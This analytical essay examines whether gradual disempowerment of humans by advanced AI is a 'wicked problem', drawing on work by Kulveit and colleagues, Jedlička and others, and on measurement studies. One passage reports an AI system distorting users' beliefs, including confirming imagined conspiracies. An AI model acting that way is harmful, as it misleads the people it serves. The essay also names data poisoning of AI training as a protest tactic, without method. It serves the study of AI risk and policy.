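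*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) argues that mathematics alone will not remove this ambiguity. It distinguishes situations where a standard of good behaviour exists and an AI system only has to learn it from situations where there is no standard to learn until the people affected have argued one out. The paper is about the safety of AI systems in general, but gradual disempowerment seems to belong to the second kind, because somebody still has to decide whose wishes an aligned system should follow when a bank, its borrowers and its regulator want different things. The alignment formulation is therefore no more definitive than the others, since most of the difficulty lies in deciding what "aligned" means.

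### Agreement about the end state

Arguably, the five accounts disagree only about causes. Kulveit and colleagues plainly describe the outcome they fear, in which people would be "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Their description includes no remedy, such as a tax, oversight rule or AI delegate. A reader could agree that this outcome should be avoided without knowing how to avoid it, which the first criterion rules out for a wicked problem.

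On this view, the five formulations are like five diagnoses of the same illness. A doctor whose patient cannot breathe understands the problem well enough to call an ambulance before knowing whether the cause is asthma or an allergic reaction. Many medical conditions are undiagnosed, and hardly anyone would call them wicked problems for that reason.

The argument works for the most extreme outcome but weakens as the outcome becomes less extreme. If people can no longer obtain food, supporters of all five formulations will agree that something has gone terribly wrong. But suppose a thousand people own all the important AI systems and use them to direct the economy, while everyone else lives on what the owners choose to give. On a literal reading, the end state has not arrived because some human beings still command resources, but someone concerned about concentrated power would say it has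 fully arrived. Kasirzadeh's end state also differs, because in her account society collapses, whereas an economy that no longer needed people might run smoothly.

Consent makes the problem even harder to describe definitively. 80,000 Hours allows that some kinds of apparent disempowerment could look like a utopia, with people flourishing in a society managed by benevolent AI systems. It sees the danger as handing over control unintentionally, in a way that few people would endorse. That makes people's approval part of the definition, so the same distribution of power could be a catastrophe in one country and a free choice in another. Matthew Barnett, replying to Kulveit's forum post *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), asked whether gradual and peaceful disempowerment might even be good. He gave the example of the aristocracy, whose loss of influence through the industrial revolution few people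 regretted.

The agreed description therefore covers the worst outcome but not where the problem begins. A government can't wait until people are hungry, so it has to pick an earlier warning sign, such as a fall in wages as a share of income, public decisions that no official can explain, or the ownership of AI by a handful of firms. Each sign matters most on one or two of the five accounts, and picking one is already a step towards choosing a remedy.

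Gradual disempowerment meets the first criterion in part. Before they have any remedy in mind, people can agree on the final state they want to avoid, but not on the earlier condition that a policy should prevent. Such a partial fit is common. Setting a tax rate also meets the criterion in part, but for nearly the opposite reason, since the task is precise and people disagree about its purpose.

### How an explanation survives contrary evidence

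The comparison with medicine omits that a doctor can run tests to tell asthma from a peanut allergy. If researchers could test the five accounts in the same way, the disagreement about causes would be temporary and the problem would not meet the ninth criterion.

Rittel and Webber did not expect this, because people in a policy argument can keep an explanation after its prediction fails. In their example of street crime, if a city hires more police and crime still rises, a supporter of the hiring can defend the theory by denying that the prediction failed, pointing to arrests or some other measure. The supporter can also blame something that interfered, such as an influx of criminals.

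Neither move has to be dishonest, since there may really have been an influx. But people can still argue that the city had too few police or that it had too many. Rittel and Webber thought people choose the explanation they find most plausible, which is often the one that suits their intentions.

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, raised what looks like contrary evidence of this kind in an August 2026 paper. He objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues both use only positive feedback, in which one change leads to more of the same. For example, losing 5 per cent of their influence in one year might make it easier for people to lose 6 per cent in the next. With negative feedback, the first loss might instead lead people to protest, so that they lose only 2 per cent the next year. Jedlička argues that real societies have always had both kinds of feedback, but that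 the gradual scenarios show people sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition.

Jedlička expects opposition because people act on what they believe is coming. Customers who think a bank will fail withdraw their money, and the bank fails even if its finances were sound. A forecast of disempowerment could instead alarm people into preventing it. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to the expected arrival of very advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development. This could happen well before the technology exists.

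He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers and may absorb job losses better than others, while the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI. The United States relies more on voluntary measures. Disempowerment that is "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it, would have to occur despite all these differences.

The charge about feedback is too strong, though. Implicit alignment is a kind of negative feedback, because a state that neglects its workers loses revenue and so has a reason to treat them better. The theory therefore includes a correcting force and explains why AI would weaken it. Kulveit and colleagues also consider unrest, and expect that a state with AI-enhanced security forces could pre-empt it. Jedlička adds a correcting force that might grow as people lose more. The dispute is then about whether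 resistance grows faster than people lose the means to resist.

### What public resistance can prove

Some people are already resisting. Jedlička cites a 2026 report by the journalist Thomas Claburn on collective attempts to halt work on the most advanced models through data poisoning, in which people plant corrupted material for AI developers to gather and use in training. Jedlička also mentions hunger strikes in 2025 and the American screenwriters' strike of 2023, in which writers demanded protective rules on the use of AI.

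If gradual disempowerment required a passive public, the data poisoning would refute the hypothesis. A defender can give the same two replies as the supporter of more police. The first is that the public is still passive in the sense that matters, because the saboteurs are few and companies keep deploying AI. Jedlička himself accepts that current protests are too small to halt AI's spread.

The second reply is that this resistance came early, while people still had leverage. Any power that data poisoning has comes from developers' dependence on the people who write the text they collect from the internet. The screenwriters' strike is a clearer case, since a strike hurts a studio only if the studio needs scripts from the strikers. A defender can therefore read both as examples of implicit alignment and count them as evidence for the hypothesis they seemed to refute.

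This is a better reply than blaming an influx of criminals, because it follows from the published theory and leads to a further prediction. If strikes work because employers need the strikers, they should work less well as AI becomes able to do more of the strikers' jobs. Researchers could compare industries to see whether the workers who are easiest to replace win fewer concessions. A clear finding that they did just as well as other workers would damage the theory, but not decisively, because workers can also win through elections or public sympathy. However, the theory predicts that those routes will become less effective too.

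Jedlička's own account is at least as hard to refute. He allows that the future could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest erupts, seemingly from nowhere, so ten years without unrest would not refute his account. A revolt might not confirm it either, since he notes that a government that suppresses an uprising can end up stronger.

The psychological mechanisms Jedlička describes can also explain both resistance and its absence. People who feel that someone is taking away a freedom tend to fight for it, but people who become attached to AI companions, or whose jobs depend on the AI industry, may defend the new order. Jedlička says that his framework is not a complete predictive model, and he leaves it to later research to specify when each mechanism would decide the outcome.

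His historical examples have a similar limit. The Luddites broke textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. These episodes make organised resistance to AI seem likely, but Jedlička grants that their direct impact was often short-lived. Someone who expects gradual disempowerment would predict roughly the same for resistance to AI.

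The recent cases refute only the crudest version of the hypothesis, in which nobody objects. They do not refute the claim that people will object and lose. The commenter wanted *Gradual Disempowerment* to include more concrete scenarios and empirical claims, and the data poisoning episode shows why that would help. A forecast that specified a type of worker, a period and a rate of success would leave its defenders much less room for either reply.

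The choice of explanation also changes what governments and people should do about resistance. If organised opposition is the main correcting force, the government should protect unions and the right to protest. If that opposition depends on leverage that AI will soon remove, people should use the leverage now to win laws that will outlast it. And if well-aligned AI is the best protection people have, data poisoning is harmful because it could damage the systems that would warn and help them.

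The ninth criterion holds. Evidence from strikes, or from companies whose directors have honest AI advisers, could make some explanations less plausible, but it is unlikely to single out one when several causes may be acting together. Setting a tax rate also fully meets this criterion, so there would need to be a special reason to call the fit distinctive. One possible reason is that the most telling evidence may arrive only after people have lost the power to act on it. That is a serious difficulty, but it concerns whether anyone can undo a mistake, which the one-shot criterion covers. The fit here is therefore rated common, to avoid counting the same difficulty twice.

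## Theory: is it a symptom of a higher-level problem?

According to Rittel and Webber's eighth criterion, every wicked problem can be considered a symptom of another problem. Someone who explains gradual disempowerment by saying that firms hand too many decisions to AI, for example, can still ask what pushes firms to do it, and that may be the problem worth solving.

Rittel and Webber describe a problem as a gap between how things are and how they ought to be. A planner looks for the cause of the gap. Removing that cause is then another problem, and the original problem is a symptom of it.

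The second claim is that a wicked problem has no natural level. A broad statement of the problem is hard to act on, but a narrow one may lead the planner to treat symptoms, so Rittel and Webber advise settling the problem at as high a level as possible. The level can't be determined by logic, so it depends on the analyst's self-confidence. They think people inside an organisation tend to set the level of a problem too low. For example, a police chief who has to name the problems of the police will probably ask for better hardware.

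The third claim is that success at a low level can make the higher-level problem harder to solve. Rittel and Webber use it to argue against incrementalism, the doctrine that small improvements add up to a large one, and give computerised administration as an example. Suppose an office that pays housing benefit saves money by moving its claims from paper to a computer system. If the office later wants to let local staff decide the difficult cases, it has to rewrite software and retrain everyone, where before it might only have changed a form. The staff who run the system may also resist giving up their control of the claims. The office faces these obstacles even if the system works well, and the better it works, the harder it is to organise the office differently.

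*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) predicts something similar if AI systems come to run power grids or the internet. Keeping the systems easy to switch off would make these services less reliable, which many people may be unwilling to accept.

### From one job to world politics

Suppose a haulage company replaces its forty dispatchers with an AI system that assigns lorries to loads. At the lowest level, the problem is that forty people need work, and one remedy is to retrain them. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that once people expect AI to take over a task, firms and workers have little reason to invest in learning it. A dispatcher who spends two years learning to manage warehouse stock may find that AI does that too. The dispatchers' unemployment then looks like a symptom of firms handing decisions to AI more generally.

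Firms have several reasons to do this. A new dispatcher needs training, while a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Employers must also follow minimum-wage and safety rules and pay social security contributions for staff, and few equivalent costs apply to AI. A government could remove some of this advantage by taxing AI labour, or require a person to approve every route. But if approval adds 5 per cent to a company's costs in a trade where profits are 3 per cent of revenue, a company that keeps it while its rivals drop it will lose money or customers, so the problem at this level is competition.

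Competition can remove the dispatchers even if every director in the industry would rather keep them. Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) compares the process to evolution. The companies that use AI best come to dominate the market and others copy them, so the AI systems that spread are those that need little human intervention to reach their goals.

A law could bind every haulier in a country, but countries also compete with each other. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes an international system with no central authority, where states put their own strength first because threats are unpredictable and help is uncertain. The ability to automate labour could become the source of economic competitiveness. A government that protects its dispatchers, accountants and engineers from AI therefore risks falling behind one that does not, even if neither wants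 to dominate the other.

The problem at the next level up is that people have no way to agree on a limit. Kulveit and colleagues quote a scenario by Critch and Russell in which people never manage to agree on when or how much to slow the technology down.

A more confident analyst could trace the problem one level higher, since states may be unable to agree because nothing above them can enforce a bargain. *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (Wendt, 2003) argues that this is temporary, because struggles for recognition and increasingly destructive wars push the world towards a single authority with a monopoly on legitimate organised violence. But people could lose their influence long before a world state arrives, and it might not help them if it did. Daniel Deudney's *The Philadelphian system* (1995), a study of the early United States, argues that a theory of security has to address despotism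 at home as well as war between states. A world government whose officials and soldiers were AI systems would have little need of its population, which is the condition that enforcing a bargain was meant to prevent. Deudney's alternative is a structure between anarchy and hierarchy, and his example is the American Union, which lasted from 1787 until civil war broke out in 1861.

*The Wickedness of Rittel and Webber's Dilemmas* (Pesch and Vermaas, 2020) instead traces the difficulty of planning to the institutions that do it, whose basic structure took shape before and just after the Second World War and has changed little while society has changed a great deal. On this view, better administrative methods cannot resolve wicked problems, and officials should treat public opposition as a chance to learn. Starting from the same forty dispatchers, someone who agreed with the paper might call gradual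 disempowerment a symptom of outdated government, while a theorist of international relations would call it a symptom of anarchy between states.

### How much competition explains

Competition is the most researched of these levels. In 2015, the political scientist Allan Dafoe asked how far technology determines the course of society. Kulveit and colleagues summarise his answer as saying that economic and military competition constrain large-scale outcomes, even if everyone can make uncompetitive choices locally and for a time. For example, any one haulier can keep its dispatchers this year, but competition may still leave the industry with hardly any in twenty years.

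Morgan MacInnes and others make a related argument about governments in International Studies Quarterly (2024). They claim that competitive pressure strongly influences how far states support human flourishing. Under competition, they write, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". A technology that seems beneficial may lower well-being if it makes unequal states more competitive.

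Historical evidence supports part of this. *Technological Change and the International System* finds that, over the past two hundred years, states adopted technology faster when the international system was less concentrated, which the study takes to mean stronger competition. It also links governments' policies to promote new technology with their concerns about growing rivalry. But competition may still leave states more than one path. The blog essay *No True Scotland* collects cases of premodern societies whose technologies diverged in surprising ways, and argues that more paths were viable than people tend to assume. How much these cases reveal about modern economies is open to dispute.

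Even a firm link between competition and adoption would not show that competition disempowers people. Kulveit and colleagues themselves say competition has also helped empower people, because states that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise calls competition without coercion a major force for human progress. If MacInnes and colleagues are right that competition makes whatever is effective mandatory, its effect on people depends on whether people are part of what is effective. Competition can therefore explain why a country would adopt AI quickly without explaining why AI would be worse for people than railways were.

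Ending rivalry between states would not remove the incentive either. *War, Interaction Capacity and the Structures of State Systems* argues that leaders compete with rivals at home and so maximise their resources however much pressure they face from abroad. It therefore questions the common view that foreign competition drives rulers to extract more from their populations. A ruler with no foreign enemies could still want AI officials because, if the ruler can control them, they will not take bribes, build a following or refuse an order on principle. Removing one cause would expose another, which fits the first part of the criterion.

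### Protecting incomes at the cost of leverage

If the higher levels are so hard to reach, one option is to deal with the lowest one by making sure that displaced workers have enough to live on. The usual proposal is to tax the profits from AI and share out the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues suggest such a tax, but they also use redistribution as their main example of a shifted burden, a remedy that protects people in one societal system by making them depend more on another.

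In a hypothetical economy that produces 1,000 units of income, workers earn 600, close to the share of American output that has gone to labour for over a century, and owners receive 400. The government taxes both at 30 per cent, collecting 180 from wages and 120 from profits, which leaves workers with 420 after tax. AI then doubles output to 2,000, while wages fall to 100 and profits rise to 1,900. The government still taxes wages at 30 per cent, which now yields 30, but raises the tax on profits to 50 per cent, which yields 950. It pays 600 of this revenue to the households that used to live on wages.

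| | Before AI | After AI and redistribution |
|---|---|---|
| Household income after tax, with payments | 420 | 670 |
| Share of that income paid by the state | None | 90 per cent |
| Total tax revenue | 300 | 980 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 60 per cent | 3 per cent |
| Revenue lost directly if a strike halves wages | 90 | 15 |

The policy is a success measured by income, since households have about 60 per cent more than before and the government has more left over for everything else. But economic leverage has shifted from people to the state. A strike that would once have cost the government 30 per cent of its revenue now costs it less than 2 per cent, and the government could take away nine-tenths of a household's income by stopping a payment.

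The policy would also make an agreement to limit AI harder to reach. Almost all of the government's revenue now comes from profits that depend on AI, and so do the payments to households. A treaty that slowed AI would cut both, so ministers and voters would have good reason to reject it. As with the computerised office, the remedy's success makes it harder to change course.

Citizens would still have the vote. Pensioners already live largely on state payments and contribute little through wages, yet governments are often afraid to cut pensions, which is a good reason to doubt that dependence on the state always leaves people powerless. But pensioners belong to societies that still need workers, and those workers expect to draw a pension one day. Kulveit and colleagues and their critics disagree about how far the vote would protect people once the state needed nobody's labour, and that question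 remains open.

A government could instead give every citizen shares in AI companies, so that income came from ownership rather than an official's decision. This would reduce the state's leverage but not remove it, because shares are worth something only while courts enforce the owner's rights. Kulveit and colleagues cite the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who consider a future in which people are too weak to preserve their property rights. They also cite the researcher Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital may not preserve power when the economy is growing fast. England's landed aristocracy, for example, began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

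Similar shifts can happen between the other systems. If the state regulates culture to protect people from manipulation by AI, it gains power over what they may say and hear. If voters get more direct control over the state to prevent abuses, anything that manipulates their opinions has more effect on policy. Leaving the state weak is not clearly safer. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025) warns that very advanced AI could push a free society either towards a despotic state with greater powers of surveillance or towards an absent one that has lost its legitimacy. A policy that reduces one of these risks may increase the other.

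### Whether AI is the natural level

The problem may be simpler than all these levels make it look. Competition, ambitious rulers and weak treaties have existed for centuries without making people dispensable. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as arithmetic, and left people to do the rest, such as deciding what to calculate. AI that can competitively replace people in almost every role would be new. Without it, there would be no gradual disempowerment, even if the other problems remained.

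Street crime has no comparable necessary cause, since it occurs in rich and poor cities and in cities with many police and few. If gradual disempowerment does have one, an analyst seems to have a reason to stop at that level, not just the confidence to do so. The remedy would be to limit how far AI can replace people.

This argument narrows the problem. It rules out competition or bad government as a complete explanation, and it gives people who disagree about the rest a shared starting point. However, AI is a necessary cause partly by definition, because "gradual disempowerment" means a loss of influence that occurs as AI replaces people. MacInnes and colleagues describe a more general problem, in which any technology can harm people if it gives an advantage to states that treat them badly. Limiting AI would not solve that problem, which could return with the next technology that made people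 less useful.

Targeting a necessary cause is useful only if someone can remove it. A house fire needs oxygen, but removing the air from houses isn't a practical way to prevent fires. Limiting AI is more feasible, but it again depends on coordination. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to evade it. If only some countries accept the limits, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have lost the most influence.

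This reply is limited because governments can agree on one restriction without ending competition in general. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments restricted chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, even though they were useful and profitable and the countries that made them were commercial rivals. Industry moved to substitutes. Restricting AI is harder because the savings often come from replacing people, so a substitute that kept people in their jobs would give up much of the benefit. But AI might also make agreement easier. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI diplomats could broker deals that now fail because negotiators lack time or information, though it predicts that AI will make blackmail easier too.

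Gradual disempowerment meets the eighth criterion. AI's ability to replace people is a better place to stop tracing causes than any Rittel and Webber could offer for street crime, but hardly anyone can act on it without first dealing with the higher-level problems of competition and lack of agreement. Many other problems meet this criterion too. Setting a tax rate, for example, leads to some of the same higher-level problems. A government that cuts its tax on profits to attract firms may push its neighbours to cut theirs, and no finance ministry can end that competition alone.

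Shifted burdens are the best reason to call the fit distinctive, since a badly chosen tax rate normally leaves a government as dependent on its taxpayers as before. The shift is still a prediction, though. It depends on how much of people's influence over the state comes from being needed, and the record of oil-funded states offers some evidence on that. Whether a government could reverse the shift belongs under the one-shot criterion.

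## Measurement: can anyone tell when the problem is solved?

A government that taxed AI profits and paid households from the proceeds could raise people's incomes while making them depend on the state. A minister concerned with living standards would call that a success, but one concerned with people's leverage over the government would call it a failure. More precise statistics would not reduce their disagreement.

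Rittel and Webber's second and fourth criteria, that a wicked problem has no stopping rule and no immediate or ultimate test of a solution, both concern the difficulty of telling when the problem is solved. Gradual disempowerment might not meet either criterion if researchers could measure how much influence people have and agree on how much is enough. So far they have made some progress on measurement.

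### What to count

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking human influence separately in each societal system.

| System | Proposed measures |
|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of GDP; AI's share, as a category separate from labour and capital; the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes; AI spending that nobody supervises; how wealth divides between industries that rely on AI and industries that rely on people |
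| Culture | The share of widely consumed content that people mainly make; how common and how deep relationships between people and AI systems are; changes in how culture spreads; AI's ability to move people, persuade them or create ideologies |
| States | The complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can understand it; AI's role in legal processes, policy-making and security forces; how well elections and other democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes |

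They also want indicators of how power passes from one system to another, for example through AI's part in lobbying.

Some of these are much easier to measure than others. Statisticians have calculated labour's share of income for decades, whereas "how well elections still influence outcomes" is closer to a restatement of the problem than a measure of it. Kulveit and colleagues also note that many of these systems have no external reference point. No society has a known amount of human influence, so researchers cannot calibrate an index of disempowerment the way they would calibrate a thermometer in freezing water.

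### Labour's share of income

American workers received 53.0 per cent of the output of nonfarm businesses in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the highest was 66.2 per cent, at the end of 1960. The share stayed between about 62 and 65 per cent for most of the post-war period and began its long fall around 2000.

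Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose by 1.0 per cent after inflation, but output per hour rose by 2.1 per cent, and workers' share of what they produced reached a record low. Relative disempowerment would produce this pattern in its early stages, but so would several other causes.

Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* attributes the decades-long fall in workers' share of GDP to weaker trade unions and the move of manufacturing abroad, and mentions AI only as a possible recent cause. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, reports the view of Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, that the economy's productivity gains so far predate AI. A rise in the share can also mislead. Few people would say that American workers gained influence in 2020, yet the Los Angeles Times' *Why are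 workers feeling so stressed?* (2026) reports that their share climbed to nearly 59 per cent that year because the pandemic cut corporate profits while government assistance for workers surged.

The choice of series also matters. Kulveit and colleagues describe labour's share of American GDP as remarkably stable, at around 60 per cent for over a century, a stability that AI might one day end. The Bureau's series, which leaves out government, non-profit institutions and households and covers about 76 per cent of GDP, shows a decline that began long before AI could be blamed for it.

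Even the latest value is provisional. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* put the share below 53 per cent for the spring. In November the Bureau called the summer's 53.0 per cent the lowest on record, so it must have revised the spring figure up to at least 53.0. A government that treated any share below 53 per cent as a warning would have had that warning by September, then learned in November that, on the revised figures, the share had never been that low.

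This measure has the longest history and the most careful official definitions of any proposed. It still doesn't isolate AI, because the statistics separate workers' pay from everything else, which includes whatever AI earns.

### How much text AI writes

For culture, the best recent measurement covers the public web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, an open archive of the web, in 71 snapshots from January 2019 to August 2026. They ran AI detectors on the pages and corrected for the detectors' mistakes, partly by using snapshots from before 2022. Hardly any pages contained AI text then, so almost every page a detector flagged was a false alarm.

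An estimated 24 per cent of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

Kulveit and colleagues proposed measuring the share of content that people mainly create. Visokay and colleagues measure something slightly different, because they count pages that a person wrote and an AI system edited together with pages that no person ever read. They also count pages regardless of how many people read them, while the proposal concerns content that many people consume. AI text is most common on the sites with the fewest important links to them, such as those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a Louisville dog-walking service. It appeared on 27.5 per cent of pages in that group, compared with 11.6 per cent on the most central sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet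 Archive.

Weighting pages by their prominence gives a lower total for the same web. PageRank, a score based on links, can stand for the share of time that someone following links at random would spend on a site. On average over the whole period, the most central sites had 4 per cent of the pages but 30 per cent of this hypothetical attention. Applying those attention shares to the August 2026 estimates gives a total between 15 and 21 per cent, compared with 24 per cent when every page counts equally.

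The trend also depends on the method. Visokay and colleagues cite work by Graphite, a marketing firm, which looked only at newly published English-language articles and found the AI share roughly flat for five quarters from early 2025. Both results can be correct, because the AI share of the whole web keeps rising as long as new pages contain more AI text than old ones. Someone who tracked only new articles would conclude that AI's advance had stalled, even if measurements of the whole web showed it speeding up.

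Newspapers are closer to what people read. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) covered 186,000 articles that 1,500 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. A detector classed about 9 per cent as partly or wholly AI-generated. For articles labelled "mixed", the detector could not show whether AI had generated the argument or only a few sentences. Just 4 per cent of the articles checked for disclosure mentioned the use of AI.

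It can be hard to tell whether even a single text was written by AI. Visokay and colleagues describe how, in October 2026, the organisers of the Caine Prize for African Writing put the winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denied using AI, and the organisers had reached no conclusion when the paper appeared.

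Even a perfect detector would leave another difficulty, because a culture can lose influence while producing more. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, although their cultures remain marginal within modern states. Human writing might likewise grow in quantity and quality while AI shapes most of what people believe.

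### Conversations with an AI system

The most detailed evidence on individuals comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer service of the AI company Anthropic. Its results are a company self-report, since two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which also supplied the data and the models that classified them. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had already co-written a paper with Kulveit arguing for the hypothesis that makes such data interesting.

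Sharma and colleagues looked for "situational disempowerment", which they define as the extent to which people's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A person's real values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for each kind of harm. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model graded the rest from "none" to "severe".

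Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, in which the AI system might badly distort someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In the worst cases, the AI system told users that imagined conspiracies against them were real. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of any kind, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software development. The study also found signs of actual harm. In 0.018 per cent of conversations, there were signs of distorted action, such as a user regretting having sent a message that the AI system drafted. This is probably an underestimate, because people who regret a message may not come back and say so.

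The 0.076 per cent figure is less precise than it looks. In a validation test, over 95 per cent of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human rating, but a moderate case rated as severe would still meet that standard. Suppose that 1,000 in every 100,000 conversations are truly moderate and the model rates 5 per cent of them as severe. That error alone would produce 50 severe ratings per 100,000 conversations, when the study's rate implies only 76. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as definitive.

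They also found that disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from around June 2025. This trend comes from a separate set of over 500,000 interactions that users chose to rate with a thumbs up or down, and the people who give ratings may have changed over that period. For instance, as models improve, fewer users have reason to complain about broken code, so personal conversations could make up more of the ratings even if people use AI in the same way as before.

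The ratings bear more directly on the fourth criterion. Users gave conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential higher approval than average, so user satisfaction is not a reliable immediate test of whether an AI system is safe in this respect. Approval was above average even when users had shown signs of adopting false beliefs, perhaps because they didn't know the beliefs were false. It fell below average when people had acted against their own values, which they more often noticed and regretted.

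A rate of zero would not show that the larger problem was solved, because situational disempowerment is about how people act within their circumstances. Under the study's definition, even a prisoner can be empowered by understanding the situation and acting on authentic values. A population could see clearly that the economy no longer needed it, act fully on its values, and still have no influence. Losing a skill also isn't disempowering under this definition unless people need the skill to understand the world or act on their values, although it may affect whether they can take work back from AI later. Sharma and colleagues do suggest a link between the two problems. If teams of people and AI systems outcompete people working alone, and the people in those teams have handed over their judgment, important work could drift away from human values well before AI works by itself.

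### Who made the decision?

Of the proposed measures, the share of important decisions that people still make is the closest to the hypothesis's central claim and the hardest to define. Suppose a bank's AI system makes recommendations on 1,000 loan applications, and a loan officer accepts 980 of them and overrules 20. The share of decisions made by people is 100% if a decision belongs to whoever signs it, but 2% if people decide only when they depart from the system's advice.

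The bank could find out more by giving the same applications to officers who had not seen the recommendations. If they decided differently on 150 of the 980 loans where their colleague had followed the AI system, the system had probably changed about 150 outcomes. This would measure the system's influence but not whether that influence was harmful, because the system may be better than the officers at predicting who will repay. Kulveit and colleagues list as an open research question how to tell AI that usefully extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence.

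The evidence from governments is mostly about AI's use in writing. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 5.8 per cent of pages on American .gov sites contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from 2.5 per cent in early 2024. Sharma and colleagues mention a 2025 report that members of the British House of Commons appear to use AI to help write speeches. Counting AI text would overstate AI's influence if an official used AI only to explain a decision that people had made, and would miss its influence if a minister followed AI's advice in a speech that contained none of its words. 80,000 Hours still lists metrics of AI's influence and plans for spotting warning signs among the things people need to develop.

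### Two societies and one index

Better data may overcome many of these problems. Imagine two societies in which researchers could measure, without error, labour's share of income, the share of major decisions that people make and the share of widely consumed culture that people create.

| | Society A | Society B |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | 55 | 25 |
| Decisions made by people | 20 | 70 |
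| Culture made by people | 30 | 60 |
| Index with equal weights | 35 | 51.7 |
| Index with weights of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 | 46 | 37 |

In society A, most people still earn a living, but AI runs the firms and ministries and produces most of what people read and watch. In society B, most income goes to the owners of machines, but people make most of the decisions and most of the culture. If labour's share of income, human decision-making and human-made culture are weighted equally, B scores much higher than A on human influence. If labour's share gets a weight of 0.7 and the other two get 0.15 each, A scores higher.

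If labour's share has weight *w* and the other two measures split the rest equally, A scores 25 + 30*w* and B scores 65 − 40*w*. The scores are equal when *w* is 4/7, or about 0.57, and A scores higher when *w* is above that. Suppose an international body declares the problem solved in any society that scores at least 45. With equal weights, B has solved it and A has not, and the other weights reverse this result. More facts about either society would not show which weights are right, because people choose them partly according to what they value.

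One way to avoid weights is to require a minimum on every measure. If each minimum is 30, both societies fail, A on decisions and B on income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that each kind of influence protects the others, and if that is right, the rule is sensible. But somebody still has to pick the three minimums, and a society with scores of 29, 90 and 90 would fail while one with 30, 30 and 30 would pass.

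A higher score may not always be better. A labour share of 100 per cent would leave no return on savings, including pension savings, and few people want a person to approve every traffic light change. The right level is somewhere below the maximum and may change as AI improves.

Such an index would also give a willing handover the same score as a catastrophe, since all three measures would be zero in both cases. 80,000 Hours mentions the possibility that people might freely leave the future to AI systems they regarded as worthy descendants. If they did, the work of preserving human influence would arguably be over.

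Governments already work with targets set by convention. Many central banks aim for inflation of about 2 per cent, although nothing in economics singles out that number, and a country could adopt a target for human influence in the same way. But a central bank has to keep managing inflation after it reaches its target, and a society would likewise have to keep meeting its target for human influence as AI systems became cheaper and more capable.

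The second criterion therefore holds, because nobody has described a state of affairs that most people would recognise as the end of the work. Many other problems also meet this criterion, such as setting tax rates, which governments never finish doing.

### What failure would prove

Failure is easier to recognise, because no choice of weights would make absolute disempowerment count as success. Permanent disempowerment would end the work of preventing it and show that the remedies had failed.

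Even then, it would be a poor test. People who had just lost the ability to feed themselves could not know that the loss was permanent, because they might recover in ten years or a hundred. Extinction would remove that doubt, but nobody would be left to record the result. The test would also apply to all the remedies at once, so it would not show which law had been useless or whether one of them had delayed the disaster by fifty years.

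Success can't be proved in the same way. Suppose a country requires a person to approve every important decision, and thirty years later its people have as much influence as before. The rule may have worked, or AI may not yet have been good enough to make breaking it worthwhile. Engineers have the same doubt about a dam that has stood through thirty dry years, but they can calculate how much water it should hold. The pressure to evade the approval rule would probably rise as AI improved, so thirty good years would be weaker evidence about the next thirty than they would be for most policies.

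This asymmetry suggests that governments should spend less effort on defining success, which people will keep disputing, and more on staying well away from the outcome almost everyone wants to avoid. To do that, they need a way to tell how close they are to it.

### Thresholds set in advance

Flood warnings are a good model for an early-warning threshold. When a river reaches a marked height, officials tell people to leave, without needing to agree on the river's ideal level. The system works because hydrologists have records of many floods and know roughly how long the water takes to rise. There are no such records for gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues list the thresholds beyond which human influence is "critically compromised" among the open research questions.

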